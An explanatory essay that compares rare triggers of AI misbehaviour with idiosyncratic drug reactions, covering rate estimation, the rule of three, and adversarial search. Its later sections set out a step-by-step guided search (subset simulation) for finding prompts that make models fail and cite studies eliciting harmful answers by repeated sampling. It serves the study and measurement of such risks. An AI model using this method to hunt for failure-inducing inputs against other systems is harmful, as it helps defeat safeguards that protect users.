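# Rare triggers of AI misbehaviour under deliberate search, compared with idiosyncratic drug reactions

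## How drug safety estimates rare reactions, and what it assumes

An idiosyncratic drug reaction is a rare, harmful response to a medicine at normal doses that depends on the patient and does not follow from the drug's known action. A few patients are seriously harmed, and usually nobody can predict which ones. Some AI systems fail in a similar way, behaving well on almost every request but misbehaving badly in a handful of unusual situations. The standard method for estimating rare harm from a drug consists mainly of multiplying a small rate by the number of people who take it. Whether this works for AI depends on an assumption about who chooses the patients, which is easy to overlook because it roughly holds in medicine.

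### Predictable and idiosyncratic reactions

The World Health Organization defines an adverse drug reaction as any noxious and unintended response to a drug at doses people normally use. Manson, van den Hout and Guchelaar (2021) use that definition in *Genotyping for HLA Risk Alleles to Prevent Drug Hypersensitivity Reactions* and divide such reactions into two types. Type A reactions follow from the drug's mechanism, so a pharmacologist can predict them. Type B, or idiosyncratic, reactions do not follow from the mechanism and are often much rarer.

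Carbamazepine, a drug for epilepsy and a severe facial nerve pain, causes both types of reaction. Its type A reactions include dizziness, drowsiness, unsteadiness and nausea. *Tegretol*, Novartis's US prescribing information for its brand of the drug, lists these among the most frequent side effects and advises doctors to start at the lowest dose to make them less likely. A small number of patients develop Stevens-Johnson syndrome or its more extensive form, toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin blisters and comes away. Manson and colleagues used a death rate of 34% for the two conditions combined. According to *Idiosyncratic drug reaction*, a glossary entry from the European patient-education programme EUPATI, most patients do not have an idiosyncratic reaction at any dose, so lowering the dose is not the obvious remedy here.

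Type A poisons are comparatively easy to catch. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009) gives the example of carbon tetrachloride, which harms anyone who receives enough of it, and notes that developers generally discover and reject such drugs before human trials. Most of the drugs that reached the market and then caused severe liver injury had not shown clear liver toxicity in animals, and their harm did not generally rise with the dose. Most of those later withdrawn had caused death or a transplant in no more than about 1 patient in 10,000.

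*A web resource for mining HLA associations with adverse drug reactions* (Ghattaoraya, Dundar and colleagues, 2016) puts type B reactions at about 20% of all adverse drug reactions. It also reports a reasonable argument that the usual description of them as unpredictable and independent of dose is largely incorrect. Researchers have linked many of these reactions to variants of the HLA genes, which help the immune system tell the body's own proteins from foreign ones. "Hidden" is probably a better word than "unpredictable", because the patient is already susceptible before taking the drug, whether or not anyone can detect it.

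### The rule of three

Suppose a drug causes some reaction in a fraction p of patients, and n patients take it in a trial. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that none of them reacts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a clean trial, set that chance at 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if none of n patients reacts, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the reaction rate is about 3/n. At any higher rate, more than 95% of such trials would produce at least one case. The rule relies on the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is very close when p is small. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* restricts the rule to samples above 30, though at n = 30 it already gives 10%, close to the exact answer of 9.5%.

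So if none of 3,000 patients has the reaction, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Trial planners can use the same algebra to work out how many patients to recruit. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a reaction that affects 1 person in 10,000, they need about 30,000 patients. The table applies both calculations to trials of several sizes.

| Patients in the trial | Upper limit on the rate if no case occurs | Chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-10,000 reaction |
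|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 14% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 3,300 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 95% |

Real trials fall near the top of that table. In *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), the FDA generally recommends that 1,500 people take a new drug before approval if it is meant for long-term treatment of a condition that is not life-threatening. Only 100 of them need to take it for a full year. If a reaction takes a year to develop and none of those 100 people has it, the trial rules out only rates above about 3%. The FDA expects some risks to appear only after approval, once tens of thousands or even millions of patients use the drug.

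Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, give an example of how little a trial with no cases can rule out. Suppose 6,000 patients take a drug for six months each, which makes 3,000 person-years, and none of them has liver failure. The upper limit on the rate of liver failure is then 1 case per 1,000 person-years. If the rate among people not taking the drug is 1 per 100,000 person-years, the trial has ruled out only an increase of more than a hundredfold.

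Drug developers can partly make up for having too few patients by watching for a milder, more common event that tends to precede the severe one. For the liver, they look for damage to liver cells together with a rise in bilirubin, a waste product that a healthy liver clears from the blood, with no other explanation for either. Roughly a tenth of patients with this combination go on to die or need a transplant. If the severe injury happens to 1 patient in 10,000, the warning sign happens to about 1 in 1,000, and 3,000 patients are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For example, two of about 1,000 patients given the blood-pressure drug dilevalol in trials had this combination. The drug did not win US approval, and a study of its use in Portugal later found fatal liver injury.

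After approval, many more people take the drug and the calculation is simpler: expected cases = exposures × rate. Novartis gives the background rate of agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells, as about six people per million per year, and the risk on carbamazepine as 5 to 8 times that. If 100,000 people took the drug for a year, the expected number of cases would be 0.6 at the background rate, or 3 to 5 in total if the drug has the effect Novartis describes. If the drug had no effect, four or more cases would occur in only about one in 300 such years. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends this kind of calculation, and suggests repeating it with the observed count multiplied by up to ten to allow for unreported cases.

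### A rate belongs to a drug and a population

Novartis estimates that the severe skin reactions occur in 1 to 6 of every 10,000 new users of carbamazepine in countries with mainly Caucasian populations, and that the risk is about ten times higher in some Asian countries. If 50,000 people start the drug, that means 5 to 30 cases in the mainly Caucasian countries and about 50 to 300 in those Asian countries.

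The likely reason is an inherited immune-gene variant called HLA-B*1502. More than 15% of people in Hong Kong, Thailand and Malaysia carry it, compared with about 10% in Taiwan, 4% in North China and under 1% in Japan and Korea. It is largely absent in people without Asian ancestry.

A trial of 3,000 carbamazepine patients in a mainly Caucasian country, where the true rate is 1 in 10,000, would record no cases about three times out of four. Using the rule of three, the investigators would then correctly report an upper limit of 10 per 10,000. But in the Asian countries with the higher risk, the actual rate is between 10 and 60 per 10,000. The limit applies only to people like those in the trial, so it can fail when the drug is given to a different mix of people.

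Even among people who carry the variant, most do not have the reaction. In a country where 10% of people are carriers and 10 to 60 of every 10,000 new users react, at most 1 to 6 of every 100 carriers who take the drug react, and that assumes every case is a carrier. The statistical link can still be extremely strong, because nearly everyone who reacts in such populations carries the variant. Ghattaoraya and colleagues cite a study that found an odds ratio of 2,504 between variant and reaction, although the confidence interval ran from 126 to 49,522.

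It helps, then, to split the rate into two factors, and Manson and colleagues do this explicitly. They estimate the yearly number of HLA-linked reactions in the Netherlands as

cases = first prescriptions × share of patients who carry the variant × chance that a carrier reacts

Their clearest example is the HIV drug abacavir. In one year, 873 Dutch patients started it, and about 58 of them carried the relevant variant. A carrier had roughly a 48% chance of reacting, which comes to 28 cases if nobody tested for the variant first. For carbamazepine, a carrier's chance of reacting was below 1%. With roughly 9,000 patients starting that drug in a year, they expected about six cases of a different severe reaction that inflames the internal organs as well as the skin.

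### The indifference assumption

All of these estimates multiply the number of exposures by an average risk. This is valid only if whoever chooses the exposures does so without regard to hidden susceptibility, so that susceptible people take the drug in proportion to their share of the population.

The condition has a short mathematical form. Let r(x) be the chance that patient x reacts, and let r̄ be the average of r(x) over the population in which someone measured the rate. Let w(x) be how many times more often prescribers choose patient x than a random draw would, so that w averages 1. Then

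rate among the people treated = r̄ + Cov(w, r)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when prescribers favour the patients most likely to react and negative when they avoid them. Exposures × r̄ is the right answer when the covariance is zero. Take a population in which 10% of people are susceptible, each with a 2% chance of reacting, and the rest never react. The average rate is 0.2%, so 10,000 indifferent prescriptions produce about 20 cases. If all 10,000 went to susceptible people they would produce 200, and neither the drug nor anybody's biology would have changed.

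Indifference in this sense doesn't require prescribing at random. Doctors choose patients by diagnosis, age, other illnesses and much else, and the multiplication still holds unless one of these factors is correlated with susceptibility, as sometimes happens. Hammad and colleagues describe how doctors are more likely to give the painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors to patients who already have risk factors for stomach bleeding, which can make the drugs appear to cause the bleeding. In another of their examples, doctors know that some drugs in a class can cause kidney failure, so they give vulnerable patients the one drug that does not, and kidney failures then occur among that drug's users even though it doesn't cause them.

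Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication and have methods for correcting it, so the assumption is a working approximation. The doctors act on risk factors they can see, to keep patients safe, and nobody in either example is trying to find the people a drug will hurt.

### From patients to contexts

In the comparison with AI, the model corresponds to the drug and the context to the patient. A context is everything the model is given when it responds, including the user's request, the earlier conversation, any documents or web pages, and the results of its own previous actions. A triggering context is one in which the model misbehaves, although it behaves well in nearly all others. The failure set contains all the triggering contexts for one model and one kind of misbehaviour. It corresponds to the susceptible population and, like that population, exists before anyone has found any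 of its members.

The natural rate, written μ, is the probability that an input drawn from ordinary use, without deliberate search, falls in the failure set. It corresponds to the share of patients who carry the risky variant. Just as the risk from carbamazepine depends on who takes it, the natural rate depends on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. The same model can have very different natural rates when used for homework and when used in a hospital.

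An input in the failure set doesn't always cause a failure, just as a patient who carries the variant doesn't always have a reaction. A language model produces text by drawing each next piece at random from a probability distribution, so the same input can give a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. The elicitation probability is the probability that a given input produces the misbehaviour when the model's output is sampled. The threshold above which an input counts as triggering is somewhat arbitrary. The risk group in medicine isn't sharply defined either. Novartis warns that the skin reactions still occur, infrequently, in patients without the known risk variants.

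With these terms the drug-safety formula carries over directly. If q is the average elicitation probability across the triggering contexts that ordinary users happen to reach, then

expected failures = number of inputs × μ × q

Suppose one ordinary input in a million is a triggering context and q is 20%. A service that handles 50 million inputs a day should then expect about ten failures a day. The rule of three also applies here, but it limits the product μ × q, not μ itself. If a developer tests 30,000 inputs drawn from ordinary use and sees no failure, the upper limit on μ × q is 1 in 10,000. If q were only 1%, up to 1% of ordinary inputs could be triggering contexts, consistent with that result.

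The formula also relies on the indifference assumption, which is harder to justify for AI models than for drugs. A doctor who writes a prescription usually can't see the patient's hidden susceptibility and isn't trying to find it. A context might come from an ordinary user with a question, an attacker who wants the model to misbehave, a program that repeatedly rewrites prompts to raise a score, or the model's own earlier actions in a long task. Anyone who multiplies a failure rate by a number of inputs first needs to know who or what is choosing the contexts, and whether that choice is related to the failure set.

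## Does anyone search for susceptible patients?

People deliberately look for inputs that make AI models misbehave, a practice known as adversarial search. Medicine has some counterparts. People who misuse opioids work hard to defeat the drugs' safety features, and antibiotics can select for a one-in-100-million mutation until most of the bacteria in an infection carry it. But nobody seems to look for patients in order to make a drug injure them. A more useful question is whether anyone in medicine searches among patients for the kind of reaction nobody can predict.

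### What a search needs

A bicycle lock with four ten-digit dials has 10,000 combinations, so a random setting has a one in 10,000 chance of opening it. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief can solve the dials one at a time and needs at most 40 settings. The chance of a random setting opening the lock is therefore nearly useless for predicting how quickly the thief will open it.

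The thief succeeds because four conditions hold:

- He gains from opening the lock. (Some searchers gain only from something that leads to a failure, and don't care about the failure itself.)
- Each try is cheap, and he can make many of them.
- He gets feedback, so one try helps him choose the next.
- He is free to choose the next setting.

Without the clicks, he could still try settings at random. This is blind sampling, in which each try is independent of earlier results. More tries raise his overall chance of success, but the chance on each try stays at one in 10,000. The clicks allow a guided search, in which his chance of success per try rises as he goes along.

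### Screening to spare the carriers

Genetic screening looks for susceptible patients so that they can avoid drugs that could harm them. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2011), in *Carbamazepine-induced toxic effects and HLA-B*1502 screening in Taiwan*, recruited 4,877 people at 23 hospitals who had not yet taken carbamazepine. They tested their DNA for HLA-B*1502, advised the 7.7% who carried it to avoid the drug and advised the rest to take it. They then telephoned everyone weekly for two months. They expected about 10 cases of Stevens-Johnson syndrome or toxic epidermal necrolysis, based on the historical rate of 0.23%, but found none.

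Galloway, Dello Russo and colleagues (2026) put the number who actually took carbamazepine at 4,120 in their British prescribing guideline, *HLA genotype testing for carbamazepine, oxcarbazepine and eslicarbazepine*. At the historical rate, the chance of seeing no cases in a group that size would have been about 1 in 13,000. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,400 on the risk for people without the variant, less than a third of the old rate. Past patients make a weaker comparison than a randomised control group, and the weekly calls may have caught some rashes early. Early detection probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the reaction can progress even after a patient promptly stops the drug.

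That last warning comes from the Health Sciences Authority (HSA) in Singapore, where the same test has been standard since 2013. According to HSA's *Reminder to verify HLA-B*1502 status in new patients of asian ancestry* (2020), Singapore had 50 cases in the five years before the change and 4 in the five years after. An earlier HSA bulletin, *HLA-B*1502 genotyping and carbamazepine-induced severe cutaneous adverse reactions*, describes one suspected case among more than 2,700 people tested, which occurred despite a negative result.

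In the covariance formula, screening sets w to zero for carriers. If every case occurs in a carrier, the covariance then cancels the average rate. Screening therefore breaks the indifference assumption, but the error is on the safe side because exposures × average rate now overestimates the harm.

*Reducing severe cutaneous adverse and type B adverse drug reactions* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2022) examined the records of 11,988 patients at a Seoul hospital that had tested their HLA genes, mostly for transplants. The results stayed on file, but hospitals rarely use them for anything else. About 11% of the patients carried HLA-B*5801, a variant that raises the risk of severe skin reactions to the gout drug allopurinol. Of the 2,782 patients who received allopurinol, 309 were carriers, which is also 11%. Doctors could have used the test results to avoid prescribing the drug to carriers, or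 to seek carriers out, but the matching percentages show no sign of either. The study covers only one hospital and one variant, but it is an unusually direct check, and its result is what we would expect under the indifference assumption.

The same records show how much the rate of reactions would rise if someone searched for carriers to give them the drug instead of withholding it. Severe skin reactions occurred in 7 of the 309 carriers and 8 of the 2,473 other patients. Giving allopurinol only to carriers would have raised the rate from about 0.5% to 2.3%, roughly fourfold. For carbamazepine in Taiwan the increase would be larger. If every case there occurs in a carrier, an overall rate of 0.23% means that about 3% of carriers react, or 13 times the average.

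Choosing only carriers could raise the reaction rate there at most 13-fold, because about one patient in 13 is a carrier. A searcher who had found the carriers still couldn't tell which 3% of them will react. This is like a bicycle lock on which only one of the four dials clicks.

Screening also takes many tests to prevent one case. Galloway and colleagues cite an estimate of 461 tests per case for carbamazepine in Asian patients. Manson and colleagues calculated 31 for abacavir in the Netherlands and 1,149 for allopurinol. Even so, testing is spreading. The British guideline recommends testing every new carbamazepine patient, whatever their ancestry. *Opportunities and Challenges of Population Pharmacogenomics* (Zhou, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK and Europe now require a genetic test before treatment with fluoropyrimidines, a family of cancer drugs that some people break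 down too slowly. The four variants in that test predict only an estimated 20–30% of the early life-threatening reactions.

### Channelling and provocation tests

Doctors can change a drug's reaction rate without looking for reactions, by steering a particular kind of patient towards the drug. Epidemiologists call this channelling. It happens, for instance, when doctors give a newer medicine to people who are sicker or who did badly on the old one, as they did with the COX-2 painkillers.

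A related shift may be under way in Britain. Galloway and colleagues think that restrictions on valproate, another drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, may increase the use of carbamazepine, which would expose more people to the risk of severe skin reactions. But the rate of reactions should stay roughly the same. Valproate is restricted because of its reproductive risks, which have no obvious connection with HLA genes, so carriers should be about as common among the new carbamazepine patients as they were before.

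The rate does move when the reason for choosing a drug has something to do with susceptibility. Manson and colleagues put a carrier's chance of a severe reaction to allopurinol ten times higher in patients with chronic kidney disease. Suppose that one in ten people starting allopurinol has kidney disease, that this share rises to three in ten, and that carriers are equally common in both groups. Taking the risk of a patient with healthy kidneys as 1, the average risk goes from

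0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

to

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7

so it roughly doubles. That is enough to mislead an epidemiologist, but nothing in the process keeps pushing the rate up. Once doctors hear that a drug is hurting a certain kind of patient, they tend to move those patients to something else.

Allergists do trigger reactions on purpose. In a drug provocation test, a doctor gives a patient small, increasing doses of a suspect drug under close observation, often to find out whether someone with a doubtful allergy on record can take the drug. In a rechallenge, a doctor gives a drug again to someone who seems to have reacted to it before. The doctor chooses the patient and adjusts the next dose based on the result, which looks a lot like guided search.

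But the patient is tested because somebody already suspects a reaction, so the test settles one case and finds no new ones, much as a software engineer might rerun a prompt from a bug report. Doctors also stop at the first sign of trouble, and they avoid the test after the most dangerous reactions. For example, Manson and colleagues note that the reaction to abacavir is more severe when a patient takes the drug again. Its death rate is low, about 0.07%, and they think this is probably because doctors usually withdraw the drug after the first reaction.

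### Searching for past cases

Lawyers can gain from drug injuries in a way that doctors can't. A firm that advertises for people hurt by a medicine is looking for susceptible patients, and the more of them it finds, the more it may earn. But all of these patients have already taken the drug. The firm's advertising can change only the last factor in this formula:

reports = exposures × rate × chance that someone reports a case

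If a drug injures 20 people and one case in ten is reported, the regulator receives two reports. If news coverage raises reporting to one case in two, the regulator receives ten reports for the same 20 injuries. Anyone who mistook reports for cases would think the drug had become five times as dangerous.

Compensation records are selective too. *Effect of Computerized Physician Order Entry Reminders on HLA-B*15:02 Screening Rates* reports that severe skin reactions made up 67% of the drug-injury relief cases reported in Taiwan between 1999 and 2023. Their share of all drug injuries must be far lower, because idiosyncratic reactions of every kind account for only about 20% of adverse reactions. Severe skin reactions are probably overrepresented because they are visible, serious and relatively easy to connect with a drug.

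Publicity may also reduce the number of injuries. Carbamazepine used to rank fourth among the drugs most often implicated in these Taiwanese cases, but it ranked tenth in 2018–2023. The same study attributes the fall to greater awareness of the risk and growing use of alternatives. The Taiwan Drug Relief Foundation, which deals with injured patients, supplied those figures and also helped to fund the screening trial by Chen and colleagues, which looked for susceptible patients to prevent more injuries.

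### People who defeat tamper-resistant pills

With opioids, the people who take the drug do the searching. OxyContin is a slow-release painkiller, and many people who misuse it want the effect of the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version designed to be much harder to tamper with. Someone who wants to get past that barrier meets all the conditions for a guided search, because they have a strong motive, can try repeatedly, soon know whether an attempt worked and are free to try something else.

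Cicero and Ellis (2015), in *Abuse-Deterrent Formulations and the Prescription Opioid Abuse Epidemic in the United States*, analysed surveys of 10,784 people entering treatment for opioid addiction. The share who had misused OxyContin in the previous month fell from 45.1% in early 2009 to 26.0% in late 2012, then levelled off and was 26.7% in the first half of 2014. They also interviewed 88 people who had misused both the original and the abuse-deterrent version. Thirty (34%) had defeated the deterrent and continued to inject or inhale the drug, and some had learned how from other people online. Another 43% had switched to swallowing it, and the remaining 23% had mainly swallowed the original version too.

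Others moved to a different drug. Of 153 people who had ever misused the original OxyContin, 51 had replaced it because of the change, most often with heroin. Only five had stopped taking drugs to get high.

Estimates of the overall benefit vary. *The effect of an abuse-deterrent opioid formulation (OxyContin) on opioid abuse-related outcomes* (2016), which several of the manufacturer's employees co-wrote, reports a fall in OxyContin abuse of 48% in poison-centre data and 32% in treatment data. Figures based on people's recall need some caution, because Green, Griffel and colleagues (2015), in *How did you know you got the right pill?*, found people reporting abuse of the old version long after the new one came out. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Revamped OxyContin hasn’t curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say* (2020), a panel of FDA advisers agreed that year that the new pill seemed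 to have reduced snorting and injecting, but saw no clear evidence that it had reduced overdoses or deaths. Tamper-resistant opioids in general are still widely misused. *Motivations, perceived risk, and tampering of XTAMPZA ER and abuse-deterrent opioid drugs* cites national surveys in which over 40% of people who misuse opioids report misusing crush-resistant slow-release products.

People who vary how they take a drug to get high are doing adversarial search in the full sense, and a safety trial in which patients swallow their pills as directed would give little idea of the results. But an overdose is a type A harm, and a large enough dose endangers almost anyone. None of these people is looking for a patient with a hidden susceptibility.

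### Antibiotic resistance

Antibiotic resistance is the nearest medical case to what happens when someone attacks an AI model, because it makes a very rare event the usual one. Suppose that one bacterium in 100 million happens to carry a mutation that protects it from an antibiotic, and that an infection contains a billion bacteria. The usual multiplication gives

expected resistant bacteria = 1,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 10

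If the mutations are independent, the chance that there are none is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Before treatment, the ten resistant cells make no difference to the patient. The antibiotic then kills all the others. If the ten survivors multiply freely, they reach a billion after about 27 doublings, and nearly every cell is resistant. The resistant share has risen about 100-million-fold without the drug causing any mutations. The original calculation gives the expected number of resistant cells before treatment, but it doesn't describe the infection that grows back.

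These numbers are realistic. *Molecular mechanisms underlying the development and spread of antibiotic resistance* reports one such mutant in every 10 million to 10 billion cells. It also reports that nearly all disease-causing bacteria divide two or three times an hour. At that rate, 27 doublings take between 9 and 13 hours. Growth inside a patient would normally be slower, since the immune system kills some of the bacteria.

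Tuberculosis usually becomes noticeable only once the lungs hold 100 million to 10 billion bacteria, according to *Spontaneous Emergence of Multiple Drug Resistance in Tuberculosis before and during Therapy*. Resistance to a given drug arises once in every million to billion cell divisions, so bacteria that resist any single drug very likely exist before treatment begins, just as the members of a failure set exist before anyone finds them. Resistance can even predate a drug's discovery, according to *The exceptions that prove the rule*. One mutation that makes most strains of the cattle tuberculosis bacterium resistant to pyrazinamide, a drug from the 1950s, is about 900 years old.

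*Addressing the Challenges of Tuberculosis* reports that patients in an early British trial of streptomycin improved most in the first three months, and that many later got worse as resistance emerged. Adding a second drug, para-aminosalicylic acid, substantially reduced the risk of resistance to streptomycin, according to *Medical management of genitourinary tuberculosis*.

The example above shows why a combination works. If resistance to each of two drugs is a separate one-in-100-million event, only one cell in 10¹⁶ resists both, and an infection of a billion bacteria has about a 1 in 10 million chance of containing one. But if a doctor gives the drugs one after the other, the bacteria no longer need both mutations at once, just as the thief no longer needs all four digits at once. If they grow back to a billion after the first drug, all of them resist it, and about ten also resist the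 second.

The dose matters for a similar reason. *Quinolones*, a review of one family of antibiotics, describes a range of concentrations, called the mutant selection window, in which one mutation is enough for a cell to grow and treatment favours the cells that have it. Below the window, resistant cells have little or no advantage. Above it, a cell needs two or more mutations at the same time to grow.

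Resistance can evolve without anyone wanting it. Mutations are random, but only the bacteria that survive produce the next generation, which has the same effect as feedback, and each new variant takes no more than a cell division. This search is over bacteria, though, and nobody picks patients for a hidden susceptibility. The harm comes from a drug that has stopped working.

### The version of the claim that survives

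| Practice | Who or what gains from the harm, or from what leads to it | Cheap tries with feedback? | What varies from one try to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic screening | Nobody | Partly: a test identifies carriers, most of whom would not react | The patient |
| Channelling | Nobody | No | The patient |
| Provocation tests and rechallenge | Nobody | Feedback, but few tries | The dose, in a patient already under suspicion |
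| Litigation and publicity | Lawyers, after the event | Yes, but only in records | The past case |
| Opioid misuse | The user, from the high | Yes | The way of taking the drug |
| Antibiotic resistance | Resistant bacteria, by surviving | Yes | The bacterium |

Drug safety has counterparts to adversarial search, since opioid misuse and antibiotic resistance both meet the conditions. But nobody searches over patients to set off a reaction that doctors can't predict. Practices that select among patients are either meant to protect them or carried out without regard to the reaction.

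A poisoner who knows about a victim's allergy is a possible exception, but the poisoner uses a susceptibility that someone has already discovered. Such crimes are also surely too rare to affect a drug's reaction rate.

Good intentions are only part of the reason, because searching over patients would also be slow and yield little information. Galloway and colleagues regard a severe skin reaction as highly unlikely after three months on carbamazepine, so someone looking for these reactions might have to wait that long to be confident a patient was safe. Each try would put a person in danger, which law and medical ethics severely restrict. The searcher also couldn't change one gene in a patient who nearly reacted to see whether it mattered. And the searcher would learn almost nothing from most tries. For example, 302 of the 309 Korean carriers took allopurinol without a severe skin reaction,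 which doesn't help predict which carrier will react next.

These obstacles mostly disappear with a language model. Someone who wants it to misbehave can send a prompt, read the answer within seconds, change a few words and try again, all without hurting anyone. The hidden group of susceptible patients is still a good comparison for the failure set. But the bacteria are a better guide to how often a determined person will reach that set, because the number of resistant bacteria after treatment depends much more on selection than on how rare the mutation was at the start.

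## How search changes the chance of reaching a rare failure

Suppose a model has a natural rate of one in a million, meaning that one in a million ordinary inputs falls in the failure set. Assume for now that such an input always produces the misbehaviour. Reaching a failure can then take a million tries, a few thousand or one, depending on how the searcher chooses the inputs.

### Blind sampling

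If every input is an independent draw from ordinary use, the chance that n of them all miss the failure set is (1 − μ)ⁿ, just as with patients in a drug trial. So

chance of at least one failure in n tries = 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ

If μ is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 0.1% after 1,000 tries, 63% after a million and 95% after three million. The chance is the same whether one tester sends a million inputs or 1,000 testers send 1,000 each.

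If each query has a chance μ of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is close to n × μ when n is small, but this approximation becomes inaccurate as n approaches 1/μ. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The model produces an average of one harmful output a day, but some days have two or more and 37% have none, so the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%.

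If triggering inputs cause the failure only some of the time, μ × q replaces μ in the formula. With an average elicitation probability of 20%, a million tries have an 18% chance of success. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general version in which every input has its own elicitation probability pᵢ:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

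"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" (Jones et al., 2025) used a language model to write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of several dangerous substances. From a small sample, it estimated how the highest elicitation probabilities (the chance that a given request produces the harmful output) grow as the number of requests increases. When it forecast the risk from 90,000 requests using only 900, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. These forecasts cover attackers who keep drawing requests from the same source without learning from the answers.

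Blind sampling can also find rare failures on a single input, because the model's answer varies. Angell and colleagues sent five models 313 plainly harmful requests, with no tricks in the wording. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For the safest model, Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Anyone who can pay for enough samples can reach a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers. Sampling starts to get expensive when the failure occurs once in a million answers, and is impractical for most people at once in a billion.

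### Multilevel splitting

Guided search can do much better by breaking one very unlikely event into a chain of fairly likely ones, as the thief did by solving the lock one dial at a time. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) breaks up a long run of heads in coin tosses in the same way. The chance of getting 20 heads in a row is about one in a million, but each toss has a one-half chance of adding the next head.

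Most problems don't come with the steps marked out like this, but multilevel splitting finds them as it runs. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced a widely used form of it, subset simulation, in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001), to estimate how likely structures such as tall buildings and bridges are to fail in an earthquake. The underlying idea is much older, according to *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016). An engineer who simulates 1,000 earthquakes may never see the building fail, but can measure how far the roof moved each time and start the search for worse earthquakes from the ones that moved it furthest.

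For an AI model, the searcher needs a score that is higher for inputs nearer to failure. The procedure is then:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from ordinary use and score them. Almost certainly, none of them is a failure.
2. Keep the 100 with the highest scores. The lowest score among these 100 sets a level that about one ordinary input in ten reaches.
3. Make 900 new inputs by slightly changing the survivors. If a change takes an input below the level, discard the change and keep the input as it was. All 1,000 inputs now come from the top tenth.
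4. Keep the best 100 of these, which sets a level that about one ordinary input in 100 reaches, and make another 900.
5. Carry on until at least a tenth of the inputs in a set are failures.

The table shows what to expect when μ is one in a million and the score is ideal.

| Set | Where its inputs come from | Chance that each one is a failure | Expected failures in the set | Total trials so far |
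|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All ordinary inputs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 2 | Top tenth | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,900 |
| 3 | Top 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 2,800 |
| 4 | Top 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 3,700 |
| 5 | Top 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 4,600 |
| 6 | Top 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 | 5,500 |

The first failure will probably turn up in the fourth or fifth set, and by the end of the sixth the searcher will have found about a hundred. The blind-sampling formula gives only a 0.55% chance of finding even one failure in 5,500 tries. That figure is too low because the formula keeps the chance per try fixed at one in a million, while here that chance rises 100,000-fold as the searcher learns from earlier tries.

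A failure with a natural rate of one in a billion takes nine sets, or 8,200 trials. In general,

average tries with blind sampling = 1/μ

trials with splitting ≈ 1,000 × log₁₀(1/μ)

If a failure becomes a thousand times rarer, blind sampling needs a thousand times as many samples to find it, but a guided search needs only three more sets.

Engineers mostly use splitting to estimate the failure rate, which they do by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Here, five steps with a probability of one in ten each and a final set with 100 failures out of 1,000 give 0.1⁵ × 0.1, or one in a million. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SCARCE* that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes ten million blind trials, compared with about 100,000 for subset simulation with 20,000 trials in each set.

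The estimate is valid only if each set remains a fair sample of the ordinary inputs above its level. The searcher therefore has to reject some changes that lead to very unusual inputs, even if they score well. An attacker doesn't need an estimate and can skip this check. Even a program that only generates many outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one carries out the first selection step, whatever the score was meant to measure.

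### A test on language models

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, ran subset simulation on ten models with public weights and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They looked for extremely long answers and, in the ten public-weight models, for answers that repeat endlessly. Length is a convenient score because every answer has one. They generated each prompt from 200 random numbers, using a fixed formula to turn the numbers into 40 tokens (words or parts of words), so that a small change to the numbers would usually give a similar prompt.

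One run was a search for prompts that made Claude Sonnet 4.6 generate at least 6,000 tokens. One prompt in ten produced 492 tokens or more, one in 100 produced 1,022 or more, and one in 1,000 produced 2,243 or more. About 233 of the 1,000 prompts in the fourth set reached 6,000, which gives an estimated rate of 2.3 in 10,000. The run took 3,700 trials.

Blind sampling would have needed about 4,300 tries on average to find one such prompt, so at this failure rate splitting hardly helps someone who needs only one. Its advantage in finding a first failure becomes large only when failures are much rarer. But collecting 233 such prompts blindly would have taken about a million tries, though some of the 233 are probably copies or near-copies, since splitting keeps the old prompt when a change fails.

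Eshra and colleagues compared their results with direct sampling in four cases, and the averages agreed. They don't claim the same accuracy for much rarer events. The rates describe prompts made from random tokens, which are unlike what people normally type. Using a different model's vocabulary to generate the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The rates therefore depend on which prompts are sampled, just as the rate of reactions to carbamazepine depends on which patients are studied.

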